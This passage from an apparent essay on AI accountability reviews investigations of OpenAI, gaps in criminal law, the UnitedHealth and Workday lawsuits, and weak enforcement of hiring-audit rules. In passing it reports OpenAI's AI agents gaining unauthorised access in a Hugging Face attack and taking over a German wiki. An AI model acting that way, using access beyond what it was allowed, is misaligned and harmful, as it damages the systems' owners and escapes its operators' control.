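Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reports that in mid-September OpenAI still had not supplied everything Alabama wanted. Robertson, who was leading the investigation and running to succeed Marshall, said the state would find out what had happened before deciding on further action. As a candidate, she has a reason to be seen confronting an unpopular company, but the subpoena gives Alabama a legal right, which the outside investigators at OpenAI lacked, to documents the company would prefer not to share.

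The EU is also investigating, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*. This is another of the OECD monitor's AI-generated summaries, so it is weak evidence about how far the inquiry has got. If the Commission found a breach of the rules for general-purpose models, it could fine OpenAI up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Hugging Face attack came three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose such fines, which helps OpenAI in that case. OpenAI may be at greater risk over the German wiki incident, which it did not publicly acknowledge until September.

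Australia's government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. In November 2026, Information Age reported that the government was planning tougher rules in response to the Medicare breach. These could require companies to report future breaches promptly, but are unlikely to apply retroactively to OpenAI, which took 84 days to report the Medicare breach.

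### Where accountability breaks down

Gaps in the law cause less of the problem than the phrase "automation without accountability" implies. Lawmakers have even begun to reject the excuse that a machine made the decision. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

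The clearest gap is in criminal law. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant its agents to do so. A human hacker who did what the agents did could go to prison. This is close to the gap Matthias described, but it concerns only punishment, because Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence, which does not require intent.

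Slow enforcement affects far more people. William Hull, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, died in February 2026 while the two sides were still exchanging documents. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026) asks the court to let his executors take his place. His estate can still receive money, but it is too late for him to receive the care he wanted.

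Laws can also go almost unenforced. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have hiring software audited for bias, with penalties that Mills puts at up to $1,500 a day for each violation. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A bigger budget and better-trained inspectors would do more here than a new law.

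Hidden evidence is harder to fix, because people who do not know that software judged them have no reason to complain. Workday's strongest argument against the 15,000 applicants is that they cannot show its software scored them, but they never had access to the records that would settle the question. Even Workday's own documents may not settle everything, since the company says the plaintiffs' expert could not study age because the data produced in the lawsuit do not include it. Mobley's lawyers complained in January 2026 that Workday had produced documents late or incompletely, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the UnitedHealth case, the court recorded that the company denied in 2024 that it used nH Predict at all. By 2026 the company was arguing that it had not used the program before July 2019 and that the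 program did not decide coverage.

A rule requiring companies to tell people when software has assessed them, and to keep a record of the result, would help with this at fairly low cost. It would have given each of Workday's applicants evidence roughly equivalent to Moffatt's screenshot.

Many harms are also too small or too tiring to pursue. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appeals against nH Predict's refusals succeeded but that only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 patients would pay for themselves or go without. Potter gives less extreme figures for private Medicare insurers as a whole, which refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the time. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million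 or so. Even if only a quarter of those were wrong, that would be 700,000 wrongful refusals in a year.

Group lawsuits let people bring claims that would cost too much to pursue alone. If an insurer overcharged a million customers by 50 dollars each, it wouldn't make sense for any of them to hire a lawyer, but together they would have a claim worth 50 million dollars. This is why Workday is trying so hard to stop its opponents from suing as a group. It argues that each employer used the software differently. That may be correct, but if a judge accepts the argument, thousands of people will be left with a right to sue that few of them can afford to use.
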